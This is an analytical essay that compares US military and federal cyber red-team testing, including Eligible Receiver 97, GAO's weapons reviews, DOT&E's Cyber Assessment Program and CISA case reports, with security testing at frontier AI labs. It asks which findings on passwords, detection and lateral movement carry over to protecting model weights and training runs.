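# What military and federal cyber testing can teach frontier AI developers, and where the comparison fails

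## Government cyber tests, AI developers, and how to compare them

A red team has permission to attack an organisation as a real adversary would, to show what an adversary could achieve. The US government has run red teams against its own computer systems for decades. The armed forces have teams that break into military networks and weapons. The Pentagon's test office (formally the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation) oversees much of that work and reports to the Defense Secretary and Congress on how military systems perform in realistic tests. Outside the military, the Department of Homeland Security leads on federal cybersecurity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tests civilian agencies and, on request, operators of critical infrastructure.

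Frontier AI developers, or AI labs, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They have a far shorter public record of such tests, and some researchers want to change that. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks possible work on AI security, drawing on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts. It places specifications for top-tier red-teaming of AI systems and their underlying infrastructure second for cost-effectiveness. Three of its authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells red-teaming to AI labs, and the paper's disclosure statement acknowledges that the recommendation could enlarge the firm's market. The proposal raises the question of how much of what government testers have found a tester would also find at an AI lab.

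### What happens in a government red-team test

The Department of Defense publishes its rules for red teams in *DoD Cyber Red Teams* (2024), an instruction that binds the whole department. (The department has since taken the name Department of War, which appears in newer documents such as *The DoW Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026).) A team needs several permissions before it can access a military network. The National Security Agency certifies that the team can imitate adversaries with minimal risk to the network. US Cyber Command then accredits it to operate across the department's networks. An official responsible for the system being tested must also authorise access for each event.

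The team's behaviour depends on the job. When it tests a system the military is still buying, it can work openly alongside the programme's staff. On a live network, only a few "trusted agents" inside the organisation know what the team is doing. They sign non-disclosure agreements, and without authorisation they may not reveal the operation's start time, the internet addresses the team uses or its objectives. They also help the organisation distinguish the test from a real intrusion. In a military exercise, the team plays the enemy, if possible by copying the methods of a specific real attacker, and it may disrupt operations only as far as the exercise's controllers allow.

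Written rules of engagement limit what red teams can do, and those limits affect how the results should be interpreted. In an exercise, controllers pace the attack to suit the people in training, while a real intruder has no controllers and can wait. But the Department of Defense requires its components to give red teams access to gateways and other network infrastructure, which an outsider would have to gain without help. A successful attack therefore shows that a route exists from the team's starting point, but a failed one is weaker evidence because an attacker with more time and fewer rules might have got through.

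Afterwards the team gives the organisation a detailed account of the vulnerabilities it found, the exploits and methods it used, and any effects it had on the mission. The organisation must write a plan showing how and when it will fix the flaws. It can leave a flaw unfixed if it documents its decision to accept the risk. Before the next test, the organisation resets the network, which includes destroying any notes that list the red team's addresses and signatures.

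Mission assurance means judging security by whether an organisation can still do its essential job while under attack. *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*, from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, applies this idea by calling for cyber testing "within a mission context". Testers gather evidence on whether a system can prevent an intrusion from disabling a function that the mission or people's safety depends on, whether it detects and reports what went wrong, and whether it recovers. By this standard, the theft of a document from a ship may not count for much if the ship can still sail and fire.

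Unlike a red team, a compliance auditor works through a list of required controls, such as encrypting stored data or reviewing access logs, and checks whether each is in place. The Department of Defense also runs assessments of this type, in which teams score cybersecurity services against set metrics. An audit covers every control on the list, including those no attacker encountered, and two competent auditors should reach roughly the same answer. A red team learns only about the paths it tried, but it can discover that a forgotten test account, an overly broad permission and an unmonitored server together provide a way in, even though each might pass an audit separately.

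Audits can also crowd out the harder kind of testing. According to Pentagon slides on the history of cyber testing, hosted by the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA, 2021), contracts for tests during a system's development came to focus on gaining an authorisation to operate, the formal approval a system needs before use. They still had that focus when the Pentagon presented the slides.

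### What an AI lab has to protect

The asset that attracts the most attention is a model's weights, the learned numbers that hold its abilities. Anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, contrasts weights with algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that improve AI systems. Weights are a discrete digital object, so a lab can keep them on central servers and control access to them, although the machines that answer customers' requests also need a copy.

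Insights are hard to treat that way. They include new model architectures, recipes for cleaning training data, and techniques that make a finished model run faster or reason better. The same recipe may exist at once as code on a developer's hard drive, in an internal document, and in the memories of a dozen researchers. Some insights are small enough to leak through an overheard phone call. They are also valuable. RAND cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

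Stolen weights give the thief a working model without any research. To use stolen insights, the thief still has to train a model, which takes chips, data and engineers, but the insights can improve every model the thief trains from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the two thefts overlap somewhat, because access to weights can reveal part of the method behind them.

Training code is the software a lab uses to turn data into a model. It contains many of the insights, and it sits in shared repositories and on the machines of the people who write it. Besides theft, a lab has to worry about tampering, since anyone who can edit the code can affect what the next model learns. The last asset is the integrity of a training run, which is the assurance that nobody has secretly altered the data, code or settings used to train a model. It depends on the data pipeline, the computers that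 do the training, and the accounts of everyone who can change either. An intruder can tamper with a run without taking any data out, so a lab that watches only for large outgoing transfers would miss it.

### Five differences between the two settings

An AI lab differs from a military command or a federal agency in at least five ways that could matter.

- Many labs depend on commercial clouds, so another company runs part of the defence. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) reproduces a January 2026 annual report in which a company warns investors about the compromise of "source code, model weights, and other assets" and counts cloud services among the third parties its operations involve.
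- Labs' systems change quickly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe developers who increasingly improve models after the initial training, and who have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres.
- Labs are private companies, and no commander can order one to admit a red team. Yet they face attackers backed by states, a threat that Gekker and colleagues consider too large for any single company to meet alone.
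- A great deal of a lab's value to a thief lies in one asset, the weights of its best model, around which RAND built its five grades of attacker and defence.
- Labs have no military mission against which to measure harm. A lab could lose its weights on Monday and serve its customers normally on Tuesday.

### When a finding carries over

A list of differences between government cyber testers and AI developers does not settle whether lessons from one apply to the other, because any two settings differ. Statisticians face the same problem when they ask whether an experiment's result holds outside the group studied, which they call external validity. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) complain that the literature on it consists mostly of "threats", or reasons a result might not hold elsewhere. Few researchers state the assumptions under which a result would hold, because doing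 so invites criticism, while listing threats makes them look prudent. Pearl and Bareinboim try to supply those assumptions for the transfer of causal effects, which they call transportability.

Their first example is a trial in Los Angeles that measures how a treatment X affects an outcome Y in each age group z. Researchers want to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at any given age is the same in both cities, they can take the Los Angeles results age by age and weight them by New York's ages:

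P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z)

P stands for probabilities in Los Angeles and P\* for those in New York, while do(x) means that the experimenters assigned the treatment instead of letting people choose it. In an invented example, 10% of younger patients and 30% of older patients recover under the treatment. If Los Angeles patients were split evenly between the two groups, 20% would recover. If 70% of New York patients were older, 24% would recover there.

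Their second example is more useful here. The researchers have no data on age, only on language skill, which is correlated with age but affects neither the treatment nor the outcome. Skill differs between the cities. The Los Angeles result holds unchanged if New Yorkers are the same ages and just learn the language earlier, but it needs adjusting if New Yorkers are older. The data on skill can look identical in both cases, so the researchers have to know how the difference came about. As Pearl and Bareinboim put it, transfer "requires knowledge of the mechanisms".

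Researchers record what they know about the two populations in a diagram of causes and effects, marking every mechanism that might differ between them. A researcher who leaves a mechanism unmarked is claiming that it works the same way in both populations. If every mechanism is marked, no results can be transferred. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim, 2013) describes the task as deciding whether "commonalities override differences".

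Red-team reports do not include the probabilities such a formula needs, but the same reasoning can be applied without numbers. For each government finding, we can ask what caused it, whether that cause is present at an AI lab, and whether the consequence there would be similar. A difference such as the use of commercial clouds matters to a finding only if it affects the cause or the consequence. The answers lead to one of four verdicts.

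| Cause at the AI lab | Consequence at the AI lab | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Similar | Carries over |
| Present, perhaps more strongly | Same kind, and one of the two is worse | Carries over in stronger form |
| Present | Different in kind | Carries over with a changed meaning |
| Absent | Does not arise from this cause | Does not carry over |

Often the public evidence will not show whether a cause is present at a given lab. The verdict then has to stay conditional.

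The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed cyber tests of weapon systems from 2012 to 2017. The Center for Public Integrity's *The military's weapons are vulnerable to hacking* reports the GAO's findings that a red team guessed a key password in nine seconds and that, in several cases, weapons makers had used publicly available software without changing its default passwords. An unchanged default is similar to a reused administrator password, since one well-known password may open every copy of the product.

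The immediate cause was that nobody made sure the software's default was changed. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) gives a broader explanation, concluding that the Pentagon had until recently not made cybersecurity a priority when buying weapons. Frank Kendall, who ran weapons buying for much of that period, disputed this and told the Center for Public Integrity that his colleagues had looked hard at the problem well before 2014. The immediate cause is safer to reason from because it does not depend on who is right about the Pentagon's priorities.

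It is also the one more likely to exist at an AI lab. GAO points out that weapons have much in common with other computer systems: they rely on commercial and open-source software, their firewalls fail if someone configures them badly, and people operate them. All of that applies to an AI lab. A lab may have fixed this weakness, for example by requiring a physical security key for every login, in which case the finding would not apply to it.

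The two cases differ in their consequences. Testers who take over a weapon threaten its ability to do its job, but that danger is largely over if the programme changes the password before an enemy finds it. At a lab, the harm depends on what the account can access. An account on an isolated test machine may be worth nothing to a thief, but with one that can read the weights, a thief can copy them overnight, and changing the password afterwards doesn't get them back. So although the way in is much the same, damage to a mission is not a good measure of the harm at a lab.

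### Published findings are a selected sample

Pearl and Bareinboim deal with naturally occurring differences, not those caused by how researchers draw their samples. Sampling differences are a serious problem for government red-team findings. The Pentagon classifies most of the detailed results. To keep its 2018 report public, GAO left out the names of programmes and tests, kept some examples deliberately vague, and promised Congress a classified briefing. It hand-picked nine programmes for interviews, including some with extensive connections to other weapons, and described the sample as non-generalisable.

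The systems that get tested also do not represent all the others. Red teams cannot meet every request, so the Department of Defense has its components report unmet requests each year and calls for a process to rank competing requests. A system may therefore be tested because someone important worried about it, or because it had reached the right stage of development.

It is hard to know whether the findings overstate or understate the problem. Well-connected systems probably offer more ways in than randomly chosen systems would. But GAO thought the flaws known to the Pentagon were likely a fraction of the total, because some programmes had never been tested and the tests did not reflect the full range of threats. Its findings also hold only for the date of each test, and a flaw that testers saw during development may be gone by the time the system enters service.

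For a comparison with AI labs, the published findings are much better evidence of how attacks work than of how often they succeed. KPBS (2018) quoted GAO's conclusion that testers had routinely found mission-critical vulnerabilities in "nearly all" weapon systems under development. Some programmes had not been tested, so "nearly all" can only refer to the systems that testers had examined. The finding gives no basis for estimating what share of AI labs would fail a similar test.

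## Military exercises and weapons tests, which measure harm to a mission

### Eligible Receiver 97

In June 1997 a red team from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, broke into the Defense Department's working networks in an exercise called Eligible Receiver 97. The declassified briefing *Exercise Eligible Receiver 97* describes it as the first large-scale test of how the department would respond to an attack on its information systems. The team simulated attacks on civilian power grids and emergency phone lines, but it carried out real attacks on military computers, including those at the National Military Command Center and several combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or for a function such as transport. Martelle (2018), in *Eligible Receiver 97*, adds that the exercise included mock terrorist attacks and hostage-taking,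 which public accounts omitted for two decades.

*Inside the NSA's Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military* (Kaplan, 2016) describes the break-ins. NSA lawyers restricted the 25-member team to commercially available equipment and software. The team spent three and a half months studying the networks and choosing computers to attack, and almost nobody outside it knew the exercise was coming. The organisers had set aside two weeks for the attack, with the option of two more, but the team needed only four days. On the first day, it got into the command centre that would transmit the president's orders in wartime.

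Many of the computers had no password, and others used "password" or "12345". NSA staff found more passwords by searching through rubbish. The Joint Staff's intelligence directorate held out longest, until a team member phoned, said he was from the IT department and needed to reset the passwords. The person who answered gave him the existing one. By Kaplan's account, the only person in the whole department who responded effectively was a technical officer in a Marine unit in the Pacific, who noticed something odd about a server and took it offline.

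Kaplan writes that the team penetrated the entire defence establishment's network, while the briefing records only intrusions into "many computer systems". In a real attack in February 1998, intruders got into Defense Department computers through a well-known flaw in the Solaris operating system. The FBI's search led to two 16-year-olds in California. According to the briefing, the incident confirmed what the exercise had found, including the lack of any effective warning system.

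Developers can learn little about an AI lab in 2026 from the passwords of 1997. The phone call is more relevant because it relied on a person's willingness to help a colleague with a routine problem, and labs also employ people who are willing to help. The finding therefore applies to a lab unless it has made it impossible for staff to give away a working login.

According to *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, a set of Joint Chiefs of Staff slides from 1997, the NSA soon sent 80% of its list of vulnerabilities to the Defense Information Systems Agency, and planners intended to test the fixes in later exercises. Two decades later, GAO's review of weapon systems showed how easily such follow-up can fail.

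### GAO's review of weapons tests

Most of the weapons in GAO's 2018 review were in the later stages of development when testers attacked them. In one case, a two-person team gained initial access in an hour and full control in a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals and could watch their screens in real time. One team downloaded 100 gigabytes of data, and another made a message appear telling users to insert two quarters to continue. One system kept out remote attackers satisfactorily, but not insiders or people with physical access to the equipment.

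The speed of these break-ins is a limited guide to security. A Pentagon test official told GAO that the time needed to crack a password is a poor measure of it, because a determined adversary can spend months or years on a target and will hardly care whether one step takes hours or days. GAO used its fastest example only to show how easy access had been.

The detection failures are more useful for thinking about AI labs. One test team worked for several weeks without anyone noticing. Another was deliberately noisy and still went undetected. On one system the intrusion alarm detected the testers, but it was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it. On other systems, the logs recorded the attack but nobody read them. When a team rebooted one system to imitate an attack, its operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal.

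Any organisation, not only one that runs weapon systems, can have more alerts than its staff can read. If an AI lab does, the finding applies even more strongly, because the lab cannot undo a theft of weights that it failed to notice.

GAO's most troubling evidence is that some programmes had not fixed vulnerabilities found in earlier tests. One test team found that a programme had corrected only 1 of 20 vulnerabilities from a previous assessment, and used the same flaws to take control again. Officials said they had identified a solution but blamed contractor error for the failure to implement it. Another team exploited ten flaws that earlier testers had reported. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often the Pentagon repairs vulnerabilities overall.

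### The Cyber Assessment Program, fiscal 2021 to 2025

The Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) runs a separate Cyber Assessment Program, which Congress established in fiscal 2003. (US fiscal years begin the previous October.) The programme funds red teams to attack combatant commands and the armed services during their major exercises, and it sends analysts to record what happens. It therefore tests networks in daily use, with their usual defenders, whereas GAO mostly examined unfinished weapons. The programme's public summaries contain few rates.

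DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* chapter for fiscal 2021 covers 45 assessments and reviews exercises from fiscal 2014 to 2020. Defenders had particular trouble detecting intruders who were moving through a network looking for their objective. Red teams had difficulty disrupting missions where well-trained people actively defended a network built on "zero trust", an approach that checks every request for data, including requests from inside the network.

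A year later, DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* chapter for fiscal 2022 reported on 49 events. At least two commands had hardened their headquarters networks so well that red teams could not break in, or could not move around inside them when they had access. The department's defences against low-level and mid-level attackers had improved over the previous decade.

DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* chapter for fiscal 2023 contains the finding that matters most for AI labs. Perimeter defences were effective at most of the commands and services assessed that year, but defences against an intruder who had already got through were often lacking. Some commands had become quicker to detect and stop red teams, but teams that got inside generally succeeded. DOT&E considered this a serious weakness because a persistent adversary will very probably get through any perimeter eventually.

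The finding on perimeters seems inconsistent with the previous year's, when DOT&E wrote that red teams "routinely breach network perimeters". Defences may have improved, or the teams may have had less time or freedom in fiscal 2023, but it is hard to tell without published counts of attempts and successes. In both years, DOT&E described commands struggling to limit each user inside the network to the data they needed. Some units also relied on protections run by a higher-level organisation and did not know that those protections had failed.

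An AI lab could have the same weakness for similar reasons. Broad access is convenient because researchers need to run models, read code and start training jobs, and a cloud company may run some of the defences. If a lab has not confined the weights to a small, closely watched part of its network, the finding applies even more strongly, because an intruder who gets past the perimeter may need to copy them only once.

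For fiscal 2025, in its annual report of March 2026, DOT&E counted more than 70 events. Its list adds up to 72:

| Type of event | Number |
|---|---|
| Physical security assessments of facilities | 9 |
| Assessments of mission effects during exercises | 16 |
| Cooperative network assessments, joint attack-and-defence sessions and tabletop exercises | 12 |
| Assessments of "non-kinetic" capabilities, such as offensive cyber and electronic warfare | 12 |
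| Persistent cyber operations | 6 |
| Assessments of special capabilities and projects | 17 |

The total of 72 events is well above the 50 listed for fiscal 2023, but the number of exercises in which a command had to carry out its mission under attack rose only from 15 to 16. At least a dozen of the 72 events tested America's own means of attack. The higher total is therefore poor evidence that the Pentagon's defences faced much more testing.

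Many of the programme's fiscal 2025 findings concerned connections between organisations. Links between systems and networks magnified the risk from local flaws, and commands had gaps in how they combined intelligence, reported incidents and deployed specialist defenders. The programme also found progress. Navy ships with an embedded cyber defence team and standard procedures reported more incidents when red teams attacked, and US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, got measurably better at combining data from its sensors.

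In the nine physical assessments, teams tested whether someone who got into a secure building could use that access to get into its computers, and at multiple facilities they could. Labs also have offices, visitors and server rooms, so the same kind of route exists there. How much it matters depends on what someone can reach from inside the building.

### Too few attackers, and fewer people to oversee the tests

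The programme's results also depend on the skill and staffing of its red teams. DOT&E described the teams in fiscal 2021 as overstretched and unable to imitate sophisticated attackers routinely. By fiscal 2022 private companies were offering experienced operators high salaries and the chance to work from home, and many accepted. The following year DOT&E wrote that the teams had lost many of their journeyman and master-level operators, and that replacing them would take many years. The problem continued in fiscal 2024, according to the next annual report. Bertuca (2025) reported in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* that testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for emerging technologies, including cyber.

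The shortage makes the good results harder to interpret, because a command that keeps out an overstretched red team may still be vulnerable to a foreign intelligence service with better tools and more patience.

Labs can offer the salaries that the Pentagon could not match, so a lab that hires its own testers would not face a shortage for the same reason. The problem would return if government red teams were asked to test AI labs as well, because those teams already cannot meet demand and would be competing with the labs for staff.

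In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts at the test office. His memo allowed it 30 civilian positions and 15 military personnel, according to DefenseScoop. Contractor support was to end within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Sources differ on the size of the civilian staff before the cuts. Military Times gives 126 authorised positions, the figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89, and a defence official told DefenseScoop that 82 civilians worked there.

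GAO found that the Cyber Assessment Program's civilian positions fell from ten to five in June 2025, then recovered to nine by January 2026. The whole office recovered less, to 45. Its list of weapons and other programmes under oversight shrank from 265 to 173 in fiscal 2025, for several reasons besides staffing. GAO also found that a halt to one support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and that the staff cuts limit how widely and deeply the office can oversee weapons programmes.

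The cuts had no visible effect on the fiscal 2025 event count, but about eight months of that year had passed before the memo. The order reduced the independent staff who plan assessments, interpret the results and report them to Congress. It did not directly cut the red teams, which belong mainly to the armed services. The cuts could therefore weaken the analysis of tests without reducing the number of tests.

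### What a campaign of several months can find

Most exercises and tests last one or two weeks. For persistent cyber operations, the Pentagon lets red teams stay on its networks much longer. One campaign in fiscal 2023 ran for about six months. Three red teams worked in several parts of the world and on the networks of many headquarters and subordinate units. The campaign contributed to two exercises, one at Indo-Pacific Command and one at Transportation Command.

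In the method DOT&E describes, the commands set objectives for the teams, and planners use intelligence about real adversaries to choose specific targets. The teams then search slowly for weaknesses and ways in without setting off alarms. Once they have access, they try to gain administrator privileges and practise lateral movement, spreading from the first compromised machine or account to others. They can choose when to cause an effect. When the exercise begins, they hand their access to the red team playing the enemy, which starts from positions that a real attacker might have spent months preparing.

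A short exercise can miss weaknesses at each of these steps. A team with a week will use the easiest route it finds and leave the others untried. It also has little reason to be quiet, so the defenders learn less about their ability to notice a quiet attacker. GAO describes an extreme case where outside factors cut a test short and left the team only 41 hours with the system. DOT&E told GAO that longer tests generally find more vulnerabilities.

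Longer campaigns also reveal routes between organisations. DOT&E sponsored six such campaigns in fiscal 2025, in which red teams used their access at some commands to prepare and target activity in other commands' areas. An assessment confined to one command could find its local flaws but miss a route in from another command's network.

In fiscal 2021 the programme supported persistent operations at six commands, but it had so few planners and operators that DOT&E called the operations more "part-time" than persistent. It reached seven commands in fiscal 2023. Congress also required persistent operations on missile-defence networks, and DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for fiscal 2024 lists that task as complete.

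The public evidence for longer tests is the test office's judgement and a plausible mechanism. Stronger evidence would come from giving two equally skilled teams the same network, one for two weeks and one for six months, and publishing what each found. Still, the mechanism probably also applies at an AI lab. An attacker who wants the weights may start with an employee's laptop and have to work through several accounts and systems to reach them, and has no two-week deadline. A two-week test that fails to reach the weights would therefore be weak reassurance. This part of the military experience applies to AI labs, although the results of a long test will become outdated as the lab's systems change.

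### Why some flaws get fixed and others do not

DOT&E wrote in its fiscal 2023 chapter that commands "almost always" show improved network and mission assurance when the programme reassesses them. GAO's example of a weapons programme with 19 of 20 known flaws still open seems to be evidence against this.

Some of the difference arises because GAO's example counts individual flaws, while DOT&E judges how a whole command performs. A command can do better overall while many of its old flaws remain, for example by repairing the few that gave access to everything else or by training its staff to spot intruders sooner. The claim of near-universal improvement also comes from the office that runs the assessments and makes the recommendations, and the office gives no figures to support it. Defenders may have learned the habits of the teams that test them, which would improve their results without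 making them much safer from other attackers.

The settings differ too. A command's staff can change the configuration of their own headquarters network, and the assessors often help them find a fix. The staff also know that the testers are likely to return. A weapons programme may depend on a contractor to make the change, and GAO notes that some deployed weapons must return to particular locations to receive new software. The periods also differ, since GAO's tests ended in 2017 and DOT&E was describing fiscal 2023.

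But commands do not always fix the flaws that red teams find. The Defense Department inspector general's 2020 *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* recommended that the head of US Southern Command rank the unmitigated flaws from red-team reports by risk and act immediately on the most serious. The public register of such audits lists four of its recommendations as open.

The findings probably differ because repeated testing helps when the organisation being tested controls its own systems, has people free to make repairs, and expects someone to check them. A single report guarantees none of these conditions. An AI lab should have more control over its systems than a weapons programme does, because its engineers can change its software directly, except where a cloud company or other supplier has to act. Finding people to make repairs could be harder for a lab if the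 same engineers are needed to ship the next model. Whether the lab expects a check depends on whether it arranges a retest. GAO's finding about unrepaired flaws therefore applies only to labs where these conditions are missing, and outsiders would need to see retest results to know which labs those are.

### How an exercise scores harm to a mission

After a red team gains access to a computer in a military exercise, specialists on the attacking side work out what the intrusion would do to the command's operations and tell the exercise's controllers, who can build it into the scenario. If the team gains control of a server that schedules cargo flights, for example, the controllers could tell the command's staff that the flights are delayed, without touching the real schedule, and see whether the staff notice the cause and find another way to move the supplies. The Pentagon says a command that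 does so has "fought through" the attack, even though its network failed.

The programme has rarely been able to test harm to missions fully. In fiscal 2021 DOT&E warned that exercise authorities seldom let participants experience realistic cyber effects, because these could disrupt other training goals. It said this gave commanders a false sense of confidence. A year later it reported that it had limited data on whether forces could sustain their missions against an advanced attacker. DOT&E has therefore published firmer evidence about break-ins than about harm to missions, which it most wants to measure.

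Some of those consequences come from equipment that AI labs do not have. In fiscal 2023, relatively simple radio attacks, which send hostile code or data in a signal that the target's own receiver picks up, caused critical mission disruptions. Testers have also studied direct attacks on the data buses that connect electronic components inside aircraft, ships and vehicles, and on the transponders that help forces tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. These findings do not carry over to AI labs because they result from the design of military hardware. Industrial control systems, which the programme also tests, are a partial exception. Data centres use similar equipment for power and cooling, so an attack on it could interrupt an AI lab's work.

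The findings about ordinary networks are difficult to apply to AI labs because the testers scored harm to a mission. A lab that judged a theft of model weights by mission assurance would give itself a perfect score, since copying a file need not interrupt anything. The finding that defences are weak behind the perimeter still applies, but while this weakness threatens a military command's mission, it can cause a lab a permanent loss even as business runs as usual.

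Some military tests have examined this type of harm. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E finished a multiyear assessment of the Air Force's research and development work. The assessment looked at cyber threats before any open conflict and identified ways data was exposed. An AI lab is more like a research organisation trying to keep secrets from a foreign state in peacetime than a headquarters directing forces in battle.

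### What an AI lab could measure instead

A lab could measure harm separately for each thing it has to protect, instead of asking only whether the mission survived. For weights, the simplest measure is whether the red team gained enough access to copy them. The team would not need to take the real file. It could leave a digital marker beside the weights, as the NSA's testers mostly did on the systems they entered during Eligible Receiver, or try to take a dummy file of the same size under the same protections.

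The second measure for weights is whether the lab could have stopped the copying in time. Let *d* be the time from the start of copying until someone notices, *r* the time from then until the lab cuts off the transfer, and *c* the time needed to copy the whole file. The lab prevents a complete theft only if

*d* + *r* < *c*

If a copy would take ten hours, a lab that notices after six and needs two more to respond stops it with two hours to spare. If the lab notices after nine, the copy finishes an hour before the lab can stop it. These numbers are invented. A thief could also copy slowly to avoid notice, which would lengthen *c* and probably *d*. But the measure avoids the objection that the Pentagon official raised to GAO about timing break-ins. An attacker can take as long as it likes to get in, but once copying begins, the lab's speed affects how much it loses.

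Recovery deserves more weight when the attack is sabotage. A red team could make a harmless, pre-agreed change to training data or code and see whether the lab finds it. Labs can save copies of a model during training, so the test could also measure whether staff can identify the last copy made before the change and how much training they would have to repeat. A lab that finds the change late loses computing time, but if it never finds the change, it may release the altered model despite having a clean backup.

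Service outages most closely resemble the military case. Testers could measure how long customers go without the service, whether the most important users get it back first, and whether the lab can keep running on its remaining computers. A command's experience of working through disruption applies directly, and the existing mission-assurance score needs little change.

Algorithmic insights are the hardest to score. A red team can list the documents, code and conversations it could read, but one page describing a new training method may be worth more than thousands of pages of routine notes. Someone who understands the research would have to judge what a rival could do with the material, and the lab would have to rely on that estimate, much as an exercise's controllers rely on specialists to judge how a compromised server would affect a military operation.

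## Case reports from red-team tests of civilian agencies and infrastructure

CISA's red teams mostly attack ordinary office networks that have staff email, shared folders and Windows accounts. An AI lab's office network resembles these far more than it resembles a weapon system. CISA occasionally publishes a case report with the tested organisation's cooperation, but without naming it. Reports from 2023, 2024 and 2026 describe tests at five organisations.

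A test usually has two phases. The team first breaks in quietly and tries to reach "sensitive business systems", some of which trusted agents inside the organisation pick as targets. Then it deliberately does things that defenders should notice, to see whether anyone responds. Infrastructure operators request these tests, but the law lets CISA look for weaknesses in federal agencies' systems without notice or permission.

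### The five tests

*CISA Red Team Shares Key Findings* (CISA, 2023) describes a three-month test in 2022 at a large infrastructure operator with sites across the United States. The team emailed seven employees, built a rapport with some of them and invited them to a virtual meeting. Two ran a malicious file. The team moved from their computers to the domain controller, the server that controls who can log in to what on a Windows network, and then spread to several sites. It reached neither of its two target systems. One required a second proof of identity besides the password, and the team ran out of time before it could try its plan for the other. CISA considered the operator's security mature, but the defenders noticed none of this covert activity.

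The longest test took about eight months in 2023, at a large federal agency. CISA published the results in July 2024 under the name SILENTSHIELD, its label for no-notice tests that imitate a foreign state's hackers. The team got into a group of servers running the Solaris operating system through a web server the agency had left unpatched for three months. It could not get from there to the main Windows network, so it got into that network separately by tricking an employee by email. Eventually it controlled the whole Windows network and had reached a machine at another agency. After five months, the agency's security operations centre, the staff who watch for intrusions, still did not appear to be investigating. CISA then told them about the test and spent three months helping them improve.

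CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, from November 2024, describes a test of about three months at another infrastructure operator. Phishing emails failed this time, but the team found a backdoor on a web server, probably left over from an earlier outside security test. The team controlled a domain controller within about two weeks and later got into several sensitive systems, though it never found a route to the industrial equipment. The defenders did better here, but only after CISA warned them about the backdoor, which it thought too dangerous to leave open. They had reduced the team's access to four machines when the team and the trusted agents agreed that the defenders should stand down and let the test continue.

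In August 2026 CISA published the results of two tests that it had run at the same time with similar methods. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that a water organisation isolated three compromised workstations in 2, 10 and 20 minutes, while a government organisation never responded effectively. The water organisation did somewhat less well than that headline suggests. After its defenders shut the red team out, trusted agents gave the team the access it would have had if nobody had noticed. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) recounts that the team then took full control of the Windows network and could read every employee's email. Defenders were late to flag some of the team's activity in the cloud, but they isolated a server on the edge of the industrial network when the team reached it. The Pentagon's exercises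 showed a similar contrast between strong perimeters and weak interiors.

### Passwords, keys and permissions

Poorly controlled accounts helped the team spread in all five networks. At the federal agency, a former employee had left a file of usernames and passwords in an open folder. Two of the accounts had broad access rights and passwords that nobody had changed in more than eight years. The operator in the November 2024 report kept the files of hundreds of users on one shared drive. The team collected 61 private keys there, which allow logins without a password. In the 2022 test, ordinary staff accounts had administrator rights on important servers. The government organisation tested alongside the water organisation had a web application that still used its default password, as did some of the weapons in GAO's review.

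Strong passwords were only a partial defence. The team tried to crack the passwords of 610 service accounts (accounts used by programs rather than people) at one of the two infrastructure operators and 115 at the other, and cracked none. It got around them by finding credentials left in a file, or accounts with more rights than their owners needed.

An AI lab is likely to have the same problem, because its programs need credentials to run unattended overnight, and the easiest place to keep a key is in a script or a shared folder. A lab founded a few years ago can't have a ten-year-old password, but newer keys can also be dangerous. Paganini writes that the team found keys to Amazon's cloud, with no expiry date, in users' home folders at the government organisation.

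Single sign-on, which lets staff use one login for many systems, can strengthen or weaken security. In the 2022 test, the team found credentials for a supplier's website but could not use them because the site redirected the team to the operator's own sign-on page. At the water organisation, the team used single sign-on to get from the office network into the cloud without knowing anyone's password.

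The harm depends on what the account can reach, as with a default password. The federal agency's most sensitive servers had no extra protection that the team could notice, so a few powerful accounts gave access to all of them. The operator tested in 2022 kept its sensitive systems on separate networks, and the team ran out of time. A lab that kept its weights on a separate network would have removed much of the cause, but the finding would apply more strongly to a lab that relied on ordinary accounts.

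### Trust between connected organisations

At the federal agency, the team looked up which outside networks the agency's systems trusted. It cracked a weak password for an account at one partner agency, used that account to find a highly privileged account at a second partner, and cracked that account's password too. CISA notes that routine assessments and audits rarely test these routes between organizations, because the networks have different owners and because legal agreements or secretive suppliers hinder testing.

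An organisation can also trust outsiders without realising it. The operator in the 2022 test treated a block of about 65,000 cloud addresses as trusted because its security staff used some of them. The red team obtained an address in that block from the cloud company, and an employee's computer was able to connect to it.

AI labs don't belong to a network of federal agencies, but they have cloud companies, contractors and software suppliers. If a partner's account can reach a lab's code or weights, the lab has the same weakness. It probably also faces the same obstacle to testing it. A lab cannot authorise a red team to attack another company, so its testers may have to stop at a boundary that a real intruder would cross.

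An organisation can also leave a gap in its defences by assuming that another organisation covers it. The federal agency's defenders did not monitor one common kind of outgoing traffic because they believed their parent organisation was doing it. Some military units made a similar mistake about protections run by a higher-level organisation, and a lab could do the same with its cloud provider.

### Missing logs and unread alerts

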